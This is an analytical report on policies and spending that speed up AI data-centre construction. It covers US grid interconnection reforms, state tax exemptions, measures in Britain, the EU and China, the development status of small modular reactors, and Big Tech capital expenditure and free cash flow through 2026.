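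Of the changes FERC asked for, I think service for flexible users has the best chance of getting data centres connected sooner. Suppose a region's lines can carry 10 gigawatts, and existing customers use more than 9 gigawatts for only 50 hours a year. A new 1-gigawatt data centre that requires full power at all times has to wait for new lines. If its operator agrees to cut back or run its own generators during those 50 hours, about 0.6% of the year, it could connect to the existing lines. The Southwest Power Pool, which covers part of the central United States, had FERC's approval for something similar before June. Large users there can take an interruptible service for up to seven years, and power plants built nearby to serve them get a faster study.

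PJM, the grid operator for a large area that includes Virginia, planned to cut power to large users that did not bring matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The decision protected some data centres from interruptions but left PJM without its chosen way of dealing with such centres.

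The grid operators filed their new proposals on November 16, almost exactly five months after FERC's orders and about as late as the orders allowed for an operator that requested the maximum delay. *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) describes the changes as sweeping. According to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026), PJM wants to study large users and new power plants together in a one-year review, while other operators concentrate on flexibility, clearer costs or users who bring their own power supply.

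A decent argument for PJM's approach is that a data centre and a new power plant beside it may need fewer upgrades together than separately. But a large batch of requests can delay the simple ones in it. Writing for an association of corporate electricity buyers, Miller (2026) argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that the plan would slow both new generation and new connections. The association's members want quick connections, so he has an interest in the outcome, but they are also the people the reform is meant to help. More than a year after Wright demanded a national rule to speed up connections, none exists, and the grid operators' proposals are with FERC.

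### Money and tax exemptions

Trump's July 2025 order also required the Commerce Department to start an initiative offering financial support, which "could include" loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output. The order itself committed no money to the initiative.

The Department of Energy closed loans of $26.5 billion to Georgia Power and Alabama Power in February 2026, according to *Powering America's AI Future*, its web page on data centre policies. The utilities are to add more than 16 gigawatts of power that they can call on when needed, and the department expects their customers to save $7 billion. A closed loan is a firm commitment, unlike most of the measures above, but data centres will share this electricity with households and factories.

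The department's Speed to Power programme focuses on the grid itself. Its main funding offer, SPARK, provides $1.9 billion to improve transmission, partly by putting better wires on existing lines. These wires can carry more power without a new route, and finding a route is often the slowest part of building a line. The funding is for the grid in general, so it could help a steelworks as much as a data centre.

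The administration has also put some costs on technology companies. Under Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, they are to build or buy the new power they need, pay for the upgrades required to deliver it and negotiate separate electricity rates. This makes data centres more expensive, but it might help companies build faster if it persuades local people that their bills won't rise.

State governments give up revenue instead of spending it. More than 30 states exempt data centres from sales tax on equipment, including the servers and chips that make up much of their cost. A company that buys $10 billion of servers in a state with a 6% sales tax saves $600 million, and it saves again when it replaces them.

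In Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, its tax exemption for data centres cost the state $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the state legislature's audit commission in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024). Good Jobs First, which tracks business subsidies, found in *Cloudy with a Loss of Spending Control* (2025) that at least ten states were losing more than $100 million a year. Texas raised its estimate of the 2025 loss from $130 million to $1 billion in less than two years. Legislators often approve these exemptions without a cap, so the cost depends on how much the companies buy.

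Supporters of sales tax exemptions for data centres point to the tax revenue the centres generate. The Energy Department reports that Loudoun County, Virginia, collected more than $875 million in tax from data centres in a single year. But that money went to the county, while the state bears much of the cost of a sales tax exemption, so the revenue doesn't simply offset the cost.

The best evidence on the effect of these exemptions is from Virginia, where the state's audit commission estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies using the exemption would not have come to the state without it. Even if that estimate is right, many of those companies would probably have built in another state instead, particularly one with its own exemption, so the exemptions are weak evidence that governments are speeding up AI.

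### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain's measures resemble America's on a smaller scale. The investor Matt Clifford wrote the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* for the government, which published it in January 2025 and accepted its 50 recommendations. The plan calls for expanding the country's public AI computing at least twentyfold by 2030 and for creating AI Growth Zones, where data centres would get easier planning approval and better access to power. The government chose Culham in Oxfordshire, home of its fusion research agency, as the first zone. It also set up the AI Energy Council, a purely advisory body in which ministers meet technology firms, energy companies and the energy regulator.

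In November 2025 the UK government also announced cheaper electricity for data centres in some growth zones. From April 2027, it plans to give them a discount of up to £24 per megawatt-hour. The largest discounts will be in Scotland, where there is often more wind power than the lines can carry south. A 100-megawatt site running all year at the full discount would save about £21 million. The discount subsidises AI, but it also helps use power that would otherwise be wasted.

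The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (April 2025) relies more on public money. It aims to at least triple the European Union's data centre capacity within five to seven years and to raise €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. If each chip uses two kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, all five would use about 1 gigawatt, a tenth of the power planned for Portsmouth. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 non-binding expressions of interest, which suggested that there would be enough applicants.

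China began earlier, in February 2022, when the government approved a national programme to build eight computing hubs and ten clusters of data centres. Several are in western and northern regions such as Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, where land and electricity are cheaper than on the coast. The programme, usually called Eastern Data, Western Computing, was largely a regional development and energy policy. It cannot have begun as a response to the present AI boom, because it started nine months before ChatGPT came out, but China could later use the data centres for AI.

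China's power subsidies are more closely connected to AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. Technology companies had complained that these chips needed more electricity than the Nvidia chips the authorities were discouraging them from buying. The subsidy therefore offset part of a cost that another Chinese policy had created, and the two together may not have made AI computing any cheaper.

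In November 2026 China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and introduce safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Depending on what the standards require, they could slow AI companies down or give them clear rules that make it easier to invest.

### The race as a reason

American officials often use the word "race". The Energy Department writes that the nation leading in AI "controls technological advancements, economic development, and military power". Wright used the same sentence about winning the AI race in the Portsmouth and Paducah announcements. FERC, an independent regulator that usually considers whether electricity prices are fair, cited the global AI race as one reason for its June orders. ABC News links the federal sites directly to the administration's aim of AI superiority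 over China.

| Measure | Kind | AI race or rival given as a reason | Other reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, January 2025 | Land, power | Yes: keeping powerful AI from adversaries | Clean energy |
| Trump's permit order, July 2025 | Permission, land, money | Partly: extending America's lead, with no rival named | Manufacturing, prosperity, science |
| Energy Department sites | Land, power | Yes | Jobs, cheaper electricity, cleaning up old sites |
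| FERC's orders | Power | Yes | Factories, reliability, protecting consumers |
| SPARK grid funding | Money, power | Only in the department's wider policy | Grid capacity, reliability, lower costs |
| State tax exemptions | Exemption | Rarely | Jobs and investment for the state |
| British growth zones | Permission, power | Partly: competitiveness | Economic growth, regional jobs |
| EU gigafactories | Money | Partly: catching up with other powers | Research, European independence |
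| China's western computing hubs | Land, power | Not at the start | Regional development, use of renewable energy |

So many documents cite AI as a reason that the citation is weak evidence of what motivated any one of them. Officials who want money for power lines have a strong incentive to mention AI, and the grid needed new lines before anyone was worried about superintelligence. The detailed provisions are better evidence. Trump's permit order defines a data centre project by its AI work, so a huge site for storing videos would not qualify. That is good evidence that the administration wanted to help AI in particular. But the order's list of power equipment includes gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal and leaves out wind and solar. A government that cared only about getting AI sooner would have had no reason to leave them out, so the order also serves an energy policy.

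Wanting to win a race is also slightly different from wanting AI to arrive as soon as possible. A government can keep its lead by speeding up its own companies or by slowing its rival's, and the United States has tried to slow China's by restricting chip exports. In principle, it could accept slower progress at home if China slowed down too. The two countries' talks are therefore a useful test of how much the building measures depend on the race.

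### Whether talk of guardrails changed anything

Trump's language about AI risk changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Three weeks later he announced a task force on superintelligence, led by the director of national intelligence. By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave America far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

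These statements are more consistent than they first appear, because Trump had come to accept that AI carried risks but still rejected strict rules and judged every proposal by its effect on the race with China.

After a summit in September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control, according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement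 from the talks included this, Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

There is no sign that this changed any measure that speeds up building. The Army invited bids for its nine bases after the Shenzhen meeting, and the conditions Cook describes cover electricity and water, not what the AI in the data centres may do. The grid operators sent their proposals to FERC that same month. In his June 2026 order on AI, Trump similarly told agencies to strengthen the government's cyber defences while keeping the country ahead in AI, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

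As of early December, government help for builders included signed loans, tax exemptions already in use and an open call for bids, while the guardrails that Trump and Xi had discussed had no published text. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, because a government could sensibly want both more data centres and stricter rules for the models that run in them. The United States and China have also had only a few months to turn general promises into rules.

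## Small modular reactors in policy, contracts and practice

American energy policy has turned towards nuclear power since 2025, and officials often cite AI as a reason. Small modular reactors (SMRs) get much of the attention because a company could in principle build one next to a data centre. In 2026 four American test reactors started chain reactions, and the federal regulator approved a Texas plant with four small reactors. But no American SMR was selling electricity in December 2026, and technology companies' contracts are mostly for power in the 2030s.

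### Why data centre owners want small reactors

Nuclear reactors split uranium atoms to make heat, and most use it to make steam that turns a turbine. Workers build much of a large nuclear plant on site over many years. Developers of small modular reactors (SMRs) want to move that work into factories, where a team can make the same reactor repeatedly and get better at it. A customer could also start with a few reactors and add more later.

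Amazon has chosen the Xe-100, a reactor designed by the American company X-energy. Each reactor turns 200 megawatts of heat into 80 megawatts of electricity, and X-energy sells them in groups of four or twelve. Voltgrid News' *Energy Northwest Cascade SMR* (2026) describes more than 200,000 graphite balls moving through the core, each containing about 18,000 coated grains of uranium. Helium carries the heat out of the core.

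The coatings should trap radioactive material even at very high temperatures. X-energy expects this to justify an emergency planning zone of 400 metres, compared with 16 kilometres for a conventional reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). A smaller zone would make it easier to put the reactor near a factory or a data centre.

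An AI data centre needs power day and night because its chips are expensive and lose value even when idle. A solar farm would need a lot of batteries to supply power around the clock. A reactor can run for months without stopping and emits almost no carbon dioxide. Operators can refuel one design, the Xe-100, while it runs. Gas turbines also provide steady power, and companies can get them sooner.

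### From a design to electricity

In the usual American process, a developer with a finished design asks the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, for a construction permit. It then builds the plant, but needs a separate operating licence before loading fuel. Meanwhile, other firms enrich the uranium and make the fuel, and a delay there can leave a finished reactor without any.

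Once the fuel is in place, the operators bring the reactor to criticality, the point at which its chain reaction sustains itself. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The reaction holds steady when every 100 splits lead to 100 more. If they lead to only 99, it shrinks to about 37% of its original size after 100 rounds, and if they lead to 101, it grows 2.7-fold.

This can happen at almost any power level, from under a watt to several gigawatts. The operators therefore still have to raise the power in stages and check that the cooling works before connecting a generator to the grid or a data centre.

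### The four orders of May 2025

Trump signed four orders on nuclear energy on May 23, 2025. *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (Federal Register, 2025) deals most with AI. It directs the energy secretary to begin designating AI data centres at or linked to the department's sites as critical defence facilities, where appropriate. The secretary must also use every available legal power to approve privately funded reactors there for AI and other purposes. The goal is to have the first reactor running within 30 months, by late November 2027.

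The other three orders mention AI or data centres only as background. *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) calls AI an energy-intensive industry that nuclear power could supply. *Reinvigorating the Nuclear Industrial Base* (2025) mentions a global race to dominate AI. *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025) lists data centres, hospitals and desalination plants among possible users of advanced reactors.

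| Subject of the order | Main instructions | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|
| National security | An Army-regulated reactor on a US military base by September 30, 2028; a reactor on Energy Department land within 30 months; at least 20 tonnes of special fuel for private projects there | Named in the instructions themselves |
| The NRC | Decisions on new reactors within 18 months; a rethink of radiation limits; 400 GW of nuclear power by 2050 | Purpose section only |
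| Reactor testing | Three test reactors critical by July 4, 2026 | Data centres as one possible use |
| Nuclear industry | Ten large reactors under construction by 2030; 5 GW from upgrades to existing ones | Purpose section only |

The orders are stronger evidence of a policy shift towards nuclear power than of a shift towards small reactors for AI. The most specific construction target for 2030 is for large reactors. The United States had about 100 GW of nuclear power in 2024, so Trump's target for 2050 requires another 300 GW. That would take 300 large reactors or 3,750 Xe-100s.

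Trump told the NRC to work faster while cutting its staff, although he let it expand some teams, including those that license new reactors. Axios' *Trump nuclear orders aim to greatly speed reactor construction* (2025) questioned how quickly an understaffed commission could decide. The NRC has since kept to its schedule in at least one important case. On November 9, 2026, it approved construction of the Long Mott plant, four Xe-100 reactors at Dow's chemical works in Seadrift, Texas. This was its third construction permit for an advanced reactor that year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026), and staff finished the safety evaluation a month early.

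Trump's order probably deserves only part of the credit. Dow's subsidiary applied in March 2025, two months before he signed it. World Nuclear News reports that X-energy's chief executive, Clay Sell, credited the NRC's efficiency and reforms that Congress had required over the previous six years.

Britain has also tried to attract private developers. Its Advanced Nuclear Framework of February 2026 sets out how they can seek government backing, which might include support for their revenue. One common form of support is a guaranteed price. If the government guaranteed £100 per megawatt-hour and the market price was £70, the plant would receive the other £30, and it would pay money back when the market price rose above £100. The guarantee makes it easier for developers to borrow, but it doesn't shorten construction. X-energy (2026) and the British energy company Centrica are aiming for about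 6 GW and expect electricity from the first site, at Hartlepool, in the mid-2030s.

### What the test reactors demonstrated

The quickest results came from the order on reactor testing. The Department of Energy chose ten companies for a pilot programme in August 2025, and the department's *The Golden Era of American Nuclear Energy Has Arrived* (2026) lists when four reactors reached criticality. Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 did so at Idaho National Laboratory on June 4, 2026, followed by Valar Atomics' Ward 250 in Utah on June 18, Deployable Energy's Unity in Idaho on June 30, and Aalo Atomics' Aalo-X in Idaho on July 4.

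The department met Trump's target of three reactors from the pilot programme on the day of the deadline, when Aalo-X became the third. The department says it beat the target, but its count includes Unity, which belonged to a separate departmental scheme called the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, as the Department of Energy (2026) noted at the time.

Operators ran zero-power tests on Mark-0, Unity and Aalo-X, in which they let the chain reaction sustain itself at a level so low that it produces hardly any heat. They can then check whether the fuel and control systems behave as the designers calculated. Passing this necessary step towards a working reactor is an achievement for a new company. It also shows that the company can obtain fuel, satisfy its safety reviewers and assemble a core.

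A zero-power test cannot show whether the cooling system can handle full heat or how the materials will hold up after years of radiation. It produces no electricity and provides little evidence of what a commercial plant would cost. The Department of Energy describes the Antares test as a baseline for later reactors that would generate electricity from 2027.

The programme was quick partly because Trump kept it outside the NRC's control. His order classifies the tests as research, "not to produce commercial electric power", which leaves the Energy Department in charge. According to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear developers hit Trump's July 4 deadline*, the department cannot license commercial reactors, so a company that wants to sell power on the open market still needs the NRC's approval. Trump also told the NRC to create a faster route for designs that the department has tested. If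 the NRC accepts the test results, companies that test early could open commercial plants sooner.

Aalo's president, Yasir Arafat, is more optimistic about what the tests mean. In a statement from the Department of Energy (2026), he says physics was never the hardest problem in nuclear power and that "our country simply forgot how to build". Aalo went from breaking ground to a chain reaction in eight months, which is good evidence that a firm deadline and a willing regulator can speed up a small test reactor. It is weaker evidence about power plants, which depend much more on turbines, cooling equipment and years of reliable operation.

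The Washington Examiner's *Trump celebrates nuclear developers who hit ambitious July 4 deadline* (2026) reports that Trump celebrated with the four companies on July 24 and linked their work to the power that AI needs. *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors* (Acharya and Tamborrino, 2026) cites experts who thought it could still be years before SMRs supplied a meaningful amount of electricity.

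### What technology companies have agreed to buy

Amazon has gone furthest towards building SMRs for data centres. It invested in X-energy in 2024, and the two companies want to deploy 5 GW of new nuclear capacity by 2039, which would take about 62 of X-energy's Xe-100 reactors. The public utility Energy Northwest would own their first project, Cascade, near Richland in Washington state. Cascade would begin with four reactors and could grow to twelve.

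In 2023, X-energy and Energy Northwest agreed to develop Cascade, but as of November 2026 they had not applied for a construction permit. Amazon is paying for development work and has the right to buy power from the first four reactors. Voltgrid News found no published price, contract length or delivery date for this power. X-energy has told its investors that the arrangements are preliminary and depend on Amazon's funding, some of which Amazon pays only when the project reaches agreed milestones.

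A promise to buy electricity helps a reactor builder more than a right to buy it, because lenders want to know that someone will pay for the power. Energy Intelligence's *Energy Northwest's Plans for an Amazon-Backed Xe-100 Fleet* explains that when Amazon announced its part in Cascade, the parties planned to add a power purchase agreement that would help attract a government loan, but they still had to finalise it.

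In November X-energy hired the engineering firm Fluor to design the part of the Cascade plant that contains the reactors. World Nuclear News' *X-energy selects Fluor for second Xe-100 project* (2026) reports that Fluor is already working on the Texas plant and hopes to apply what it learns there to Cascade.

A second Amazon project, with twelve reactors at a former coal plant in Indiana, is at an earlier stage. Amazon, X-energy and the utility AEP agreed in October 2026 to explore it. If they go ahead, Amazon will buy the power under a long-term contract that covers the cost of building and running the plant, according to Walton (2026), in *AEP signs 960-MW Indiana nuclear pact with Amazon, X-energy*. Udinmwen (2026), in *X-energy and Amazon plan 12 nuclear reactors*, calls the timeline uncertain even for the 2030s.

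| Deal | Capacity | What the buyer has committed to | Licence | Expected power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and X-energy, Cascade | 320 MW, up to 960 MW | Development funding; an option to buy the first 320 MW | No application in November 2026 | Mid-2030s |
| Amazon, X-energy and AEP, Indiana | 960 MW | To explore the project; would buy the power if it is built | Still choosing whether to proceed | 2030s, uncertain |
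| Google and Kairos Power | Up to 500 MW, starting with 50 MW in Tennessee | A development agreement; the Tennessee Valley Authority will buy the first plant's power | Construction permit from 2024; needs an operating licence | 2030 for the first, 2035 for all |
| Meta and Oklo, Ohio | 1.2 GW | Funding for development, with early payment for power | Needs a commercial licence | From 2030 |
| Meta and TerraPower | Two reactors, up to eight | Funding for early work on two; rights to power from six more | No site chosen in January 2026 | From 2032 |
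| Dow and X-energy, Texas (not for AI) | 320 MW | No decision to build | Construction permit, November 2026 | Early 2030s |

Meta (2026) said its nuclear agreements would support up to 6.6 GW of "new and existing" energy by 2035. About a third of this, 2,176 MW, will come from two Ohio plants that are already running, according to World Nuclear News' *Meta announces 'landmark' agreements for new nuclear*. Another 433 MW will come from upgrades to existing plants, according to TechInformed. The remaining 4 GW or so would come from reactors that have not been built yet.

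Meta's two reactor developers, TerraPower and Oklo, are also at different stages. When Meta signed with TerraPower, which Bill Gates co-founded, the companies had not decided where to build. The American Nuclear Society's *Meta's new nuclear deals with Oklo and TerraPower* describes the terms as less developed than Oklo's. Oklo has a location in Pike County, Ohio, where its first reactors could start as soon as 2030, according to NucNet (2026). After its zero-power test, Aalo, which has a deal with the data centre builder Crusoe, would need to build a commercial plant and get a licence to run it.

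X-energy's Texas project is its most advanced, and it has little to do with AI. The reactors would mainly make steam for Dow's chemical works and send spare electricity to the grid. Dow has permission to build the plant but hasn't decided whether to. It expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027, begin construction later this decade and start the plant early next decade, subject to its cost. The government is covering part of that cost, and in August 2026 X-energy said it would receive another $1 billion, according to the American Nuclear Society's *X-energy, TerraPower share updates on advanced reactor projects* (2026).

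### Old reactors and large ones

Technology companies can get more nuclear power this decade from existing reactors than from small modular ones. Google is working with NextEra Energy to restart the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, which would supply over 600 megawatts. Constellation plans to restart the 835-megawatt Crane plant in Pennsylvania, formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1, and sell its output to Microsoft. The Energy Department has supported Crane and the 800-megawatt Palisades plant in Michigan. Together the three plants could produce more than 2,200 megawatts, seven times as much as the first stage of Cascade.

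Operators can also get more electricity from a working reactor by upgrading its turbines and other equipment. In October 2026 Google agreed to buy power from upgrades to 11 of Constellation's reactors, which should add 890 megawatts by the end of 2032, or 81 megawatts per reactor, almost exactly the output of an Xe-100. Google's *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants* (Corio, 2026) says that the fastest new power often comes from existing infrastructure. Google has a financial interest in praising its own deal, but it is also paying for small reactors, so it has little reason to exaggerate the advantage of old ones.

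Unlike Meta's purchases from plants that were running anyway, these projects add electricity to the grid. But neither they nor the Energy Department's June 2026 loans provide evidence about whether SMRs work commercially. The loans will pay for parts with long delivery times so that developers can build ten large reactors sooner.

### Disputes about cost, delay and fuel

Critics of SMRs often cite a project planned by the developer NuScale and a group of small public utilities, mostly in Utah. They wanted to build six reactors in Idaho, totalling 462 megawatts, and start the first in 2029. By early 2023 the expected price of the power had risen from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, even with federal subsidies. Too few towns signed up to buy the power, and the partners cancelled the project that November.

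Economies of scale give a general reason to expect small reactors to be expensive for the power they produce. Engineers often estimate that a plant's cost rises with its capacity to the power of 0.6, so a plant twice as big costs only about 1.5 times as much. By this rule, an 80-megawatt reactor would cost 22% as much as a one-gigawatt reactor but produce only 8% of the power, making each megawatt about 2.7 times as expensive.

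Factory production would have to make up the difference. If costs fell by 20% every time the number of reactors built doubled, the small design would catch up at around the 23rd reactor. If they fell by only 10%, it would take about 770 reactors. X-energy's projects in Texas, Washington and Indiana could include 28 reactors in total, so its economic case depends heavily on how quickly costs fall. This comparison is rough, because reactors at one site can share equipment, and large reactors have often cost far more than planned.

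X-energy's managers emphasise this kind of learning when they explain why they want the same contractors on several projects. The company also has a better customer than NuScale had. The Utah towns had to worry about household bills, whereas any extra Amazon paid for electricity would be small next to the cost of its chips. Under the proposed Indiana contract, Amazon would cover the plant's costs, which addresses the problem that ended the NuScale project. But the contract would also make X-energy dependent on one buyer, which might lose interest if the reactors were late.

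Fuel supply could cause delays even if the money is available. The Xe-100 uses high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), in which between 5% and 20% of the uranium is uranium-235, the type that splits easily. Today's large reactors use fuel with less than 5%. Few companies can make HALEU, and Utility Dive notes that an American ban on Russian uranium will remove a key supplier starting in 2028.

Sell said the Energy Department had promised 7.6 tons of HALEU for the first fuel load in Texas, according to MarketBeat (2026). At that rate, the 20 tonnes in Trump's order would start about ten Xe-100s, totaling roughly 800 megawatts. Sell expects enrichment companies to supply later needs in the early 2030s. Orano's Project IKE, a large enrichment plant planned for Tennessee, won't help at first. It is designed to enrich uranium to no more than 10% uranium-235, and the NRC now aims to finish its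 review in June 2027 instead of April, according to Voltgrid News' *Orano's Project IKE* (2026).

X-energy is building a factory to turn HALEU into the coated grains and pebbles. The company says the factory is licensed, should be complete by the first half of 2028, and will be able to supply 11 reactors. This is solid progress on one part of the problem, but the factory will still need uranium from another supplier. Some other SMRs avoid the problem. GE Vernova Hitachi's BWRX-300, for instance, uses the same kind of fuel as large reactors.

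### Disputes about safety

Trump's order on the NRC challenges the linear no-threshold model, a basic assumption of radiation protection. Under this model, any dose of radiation carries some risk, and the risk is proportional to the dose. The order says the model lacks a sound scientific basis and leads regulators to spend effort on trivial dangers. It tells the NRC to consider fixed limits instead. Many radiation experts still defend the model as a cautious guide, because the effects of very small doses are too slight to measure reliably.

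Another objection is that the Department of Energy both promotes the test reactors and approves them. Under the testing order, a team that answers directly to the energy secretary must help each applicant get through the process quickly. Congress created the NRC in the 1970s largely to separate promotion from approval. NPR reported in January 2026 that the department had also rewritten its internal safety rules for the programme without publishing them, and had removed hundreds of pages of requirements.

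The Xe-100 relies on the coatings of its fuel grains to hold in radioactive material, whereas a conventional reactor also has a thick containment building. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists has long criticised this approach because it leaves less protection if the fuel performs worse than expected. X-energy replies that the physics of the fuel prevents the accidents that such a building is meant to contain. Tests of the fuel pebbles at Idaho National Laboratory should help show how well the coatings hold up.

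The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the Texas permit proved that the agency could do "rigorous safety reviews on predictable timelines". Regulators can shorten a review without making it less careful by settling questions earlier or not repeating work. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear EOs* reports that an expert group convened by the society thought the 2025 orders were a positive trend but that the details would matter. The zero-power tests provide little evidence either way about safety, because a reactor that makes almost no heat cannot have the kind of accident that the strictest rules exist to prevent.

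### How much could reach AI before 2030

None of the deals in the table is due to deliver electricity before 2030, and only Kairos and Oklo are aiming for that year. The dates for the rest look realistic or even optimistic. If Dow's plant starts operating in the early 2030s, it will have taken at least six years from application to operation. If Cascade's developers applied in early 2027 and took as long, their plant would start operating in 2033 at the earliest, which fits the mid-2030s date in Wikipedia's entry *Xe-100*.

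The companies in the test programmes could be quicker, because their reactors are smaller and the Energy Department wants one running on its land by late 2027. Aalo-X is designed to produce 10 megawatts. Ten reactors of that size would supply data centres with 100 megawatts, about 1% of what the AI chips sold by the start of 2026 need. Reaching that by the end of 2029 would require several companies to go from tests to dependable power in three years, and the actual amount will probably be smaller and could easily be zero.

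SMRs are very unlikely to speed up AI development this decade. Developers can build a data centre much faster than anyone has yet built a commercial SMR, so they need other power for the data centres they are starting now. SMRs could matter in the 2030s if a lack of electricity is still limiting AI development by then. But even Amazon's full 5 GW, due by 2039, would be only half the power SB Energy plans for its single site at Portsmouth.

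## What company accounts show about AI spending

Technology companies are paying for data centres long before most of the new reactors could power them. Their capital expenditure has grown by a larger percentage every year since 2023, and at several companies it now exceeds cash from operations. The accounts are strong evidence that companies are adding resources to AI faster than before, but much weaker evidence of what they expect AI to become. Two researchers have tried to infer those expectations from the spending.

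### Capital spending since 2022

Five American companies account for most spending on AI infrastructure. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) compiles the five companies' capital expenditure, in billions of dollars, from filings and forecasts.

| Year | Amazon | Alphabet (Google) | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | 155 |
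| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | 150 |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | 226 |
| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | 381 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | 755 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 | 1,090 |

Spending was roughly flat in 2022 and 2023. It then rose by 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025, and the forecasts imply a rise of 98% in 2026. The 2027 figures are much less certain. None of the companies had published a formal forecast for that year, so Wachter and Wachter estimated each figure from contracts, leases and revenue targets.

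The June forecast for 2026 already looks a little low. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. By October they expected to spend $720–740 billion for the full year, compared with $690 billion for the four in the table.

### What the totals include and miss

The totals include spending unrelated to AI. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warn in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, that this makes the level of AI investment hard to judge, even though the upward trend clearly reflects AI.

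As a rough estimate, if none of the $155 billion in 2022 was for AI and the companies still spend that much on other things, AI would account for the other $600 billion in 2026, about 80% of the total. But spending on other things may have grown too. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter. The remaining $27.6 billion, which pays for warehouses among other things, was over 40% of everything Amazon spent in 2022.

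The totals also miss a good deal of AI investment, because companies increasingly rent data centres that someone else has built. Meta is providing 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of two projects in Louisiana and Texas, and its partners must provide the other $33 billion or so. Meta will start paying rent on the data centres in 2028 and 2029. Wachter and Wachter estimate that xAI and four smaller companies that rent out AI computing spent another $38 billion in 2025, which would add 10% to that year's total.

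Companies may also be paying more for the same equipment. AI servers need a lot of fast memory, which has become much more expensive since late 2025. Soto and colleagues suggest using Korean export prices to track these costs, since Samsung and SK Hynix make about 70% of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory. If memory makes up a fifth of a server's cost and its price triples, the server costs 40% more without being any faster.

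AI chips, however, have become much cheaper per unit of computing power. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, faster than the near-doubling of capital spending in 2026. Higher component prices can therefore explain some of the increase in spending, but not most of it.

### Spending more than comes in

Free cash flow is the cash that a company's operations bring in, minus its capital expenditure. Meta's operations brought in about $32.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and its capital expenditure was $34.9 billion, so its free cash flow was about minus $2.1 billion. A year earlier it was about $10.6 billion.

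Amazon had the largest shortfall, $33.5 billion, according to 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*. Alphabet was $9.1 billion short, partly because it had paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine. Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over. Over the previous twelve months, the four companies together generated $62 billion of free cash flow, 70% less than in the twelve months before.

A company can have negative free cash flow even when its investments are going well. Suppose every dollar it spends on servers brings in 50 cents a year for four years, starting the year after. If it spends $100 billion in one year and $200 billion in the next, it receives only $50 billion in the second year and is $150 billion short, although it will eventually double its money. The danger is that it has to keep finding cash before it knows whether the later income will arrive.

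Investors seem to be getting less patient. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) describes them as increasingly wary of data centre spending, and *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026) reports a similar reaction to Amazon's results. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6%, their worst day since the company went public, even though its cloud revenue had doubled in a year. Its advertising revenue also disappointed investors, so AI spending was probably only part of the reason.

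The companies have to cover any shortfall by drawing on savings, selling shares or borrowing. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, and Oracle announced a plan in February 2026 to raise $50 billion through debt and new shares. The rating agency S&P expects the five companies in the table and SpaceX to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company can fund its plan.

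### Promises to buy

The companies have also signed contracts for later years. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, including computing equipment and energy. That was more than four times its expected capital expenditure for the year. It had another $152 billion in obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. Microsoft's leases that had not yet begun more than doubled, from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026.

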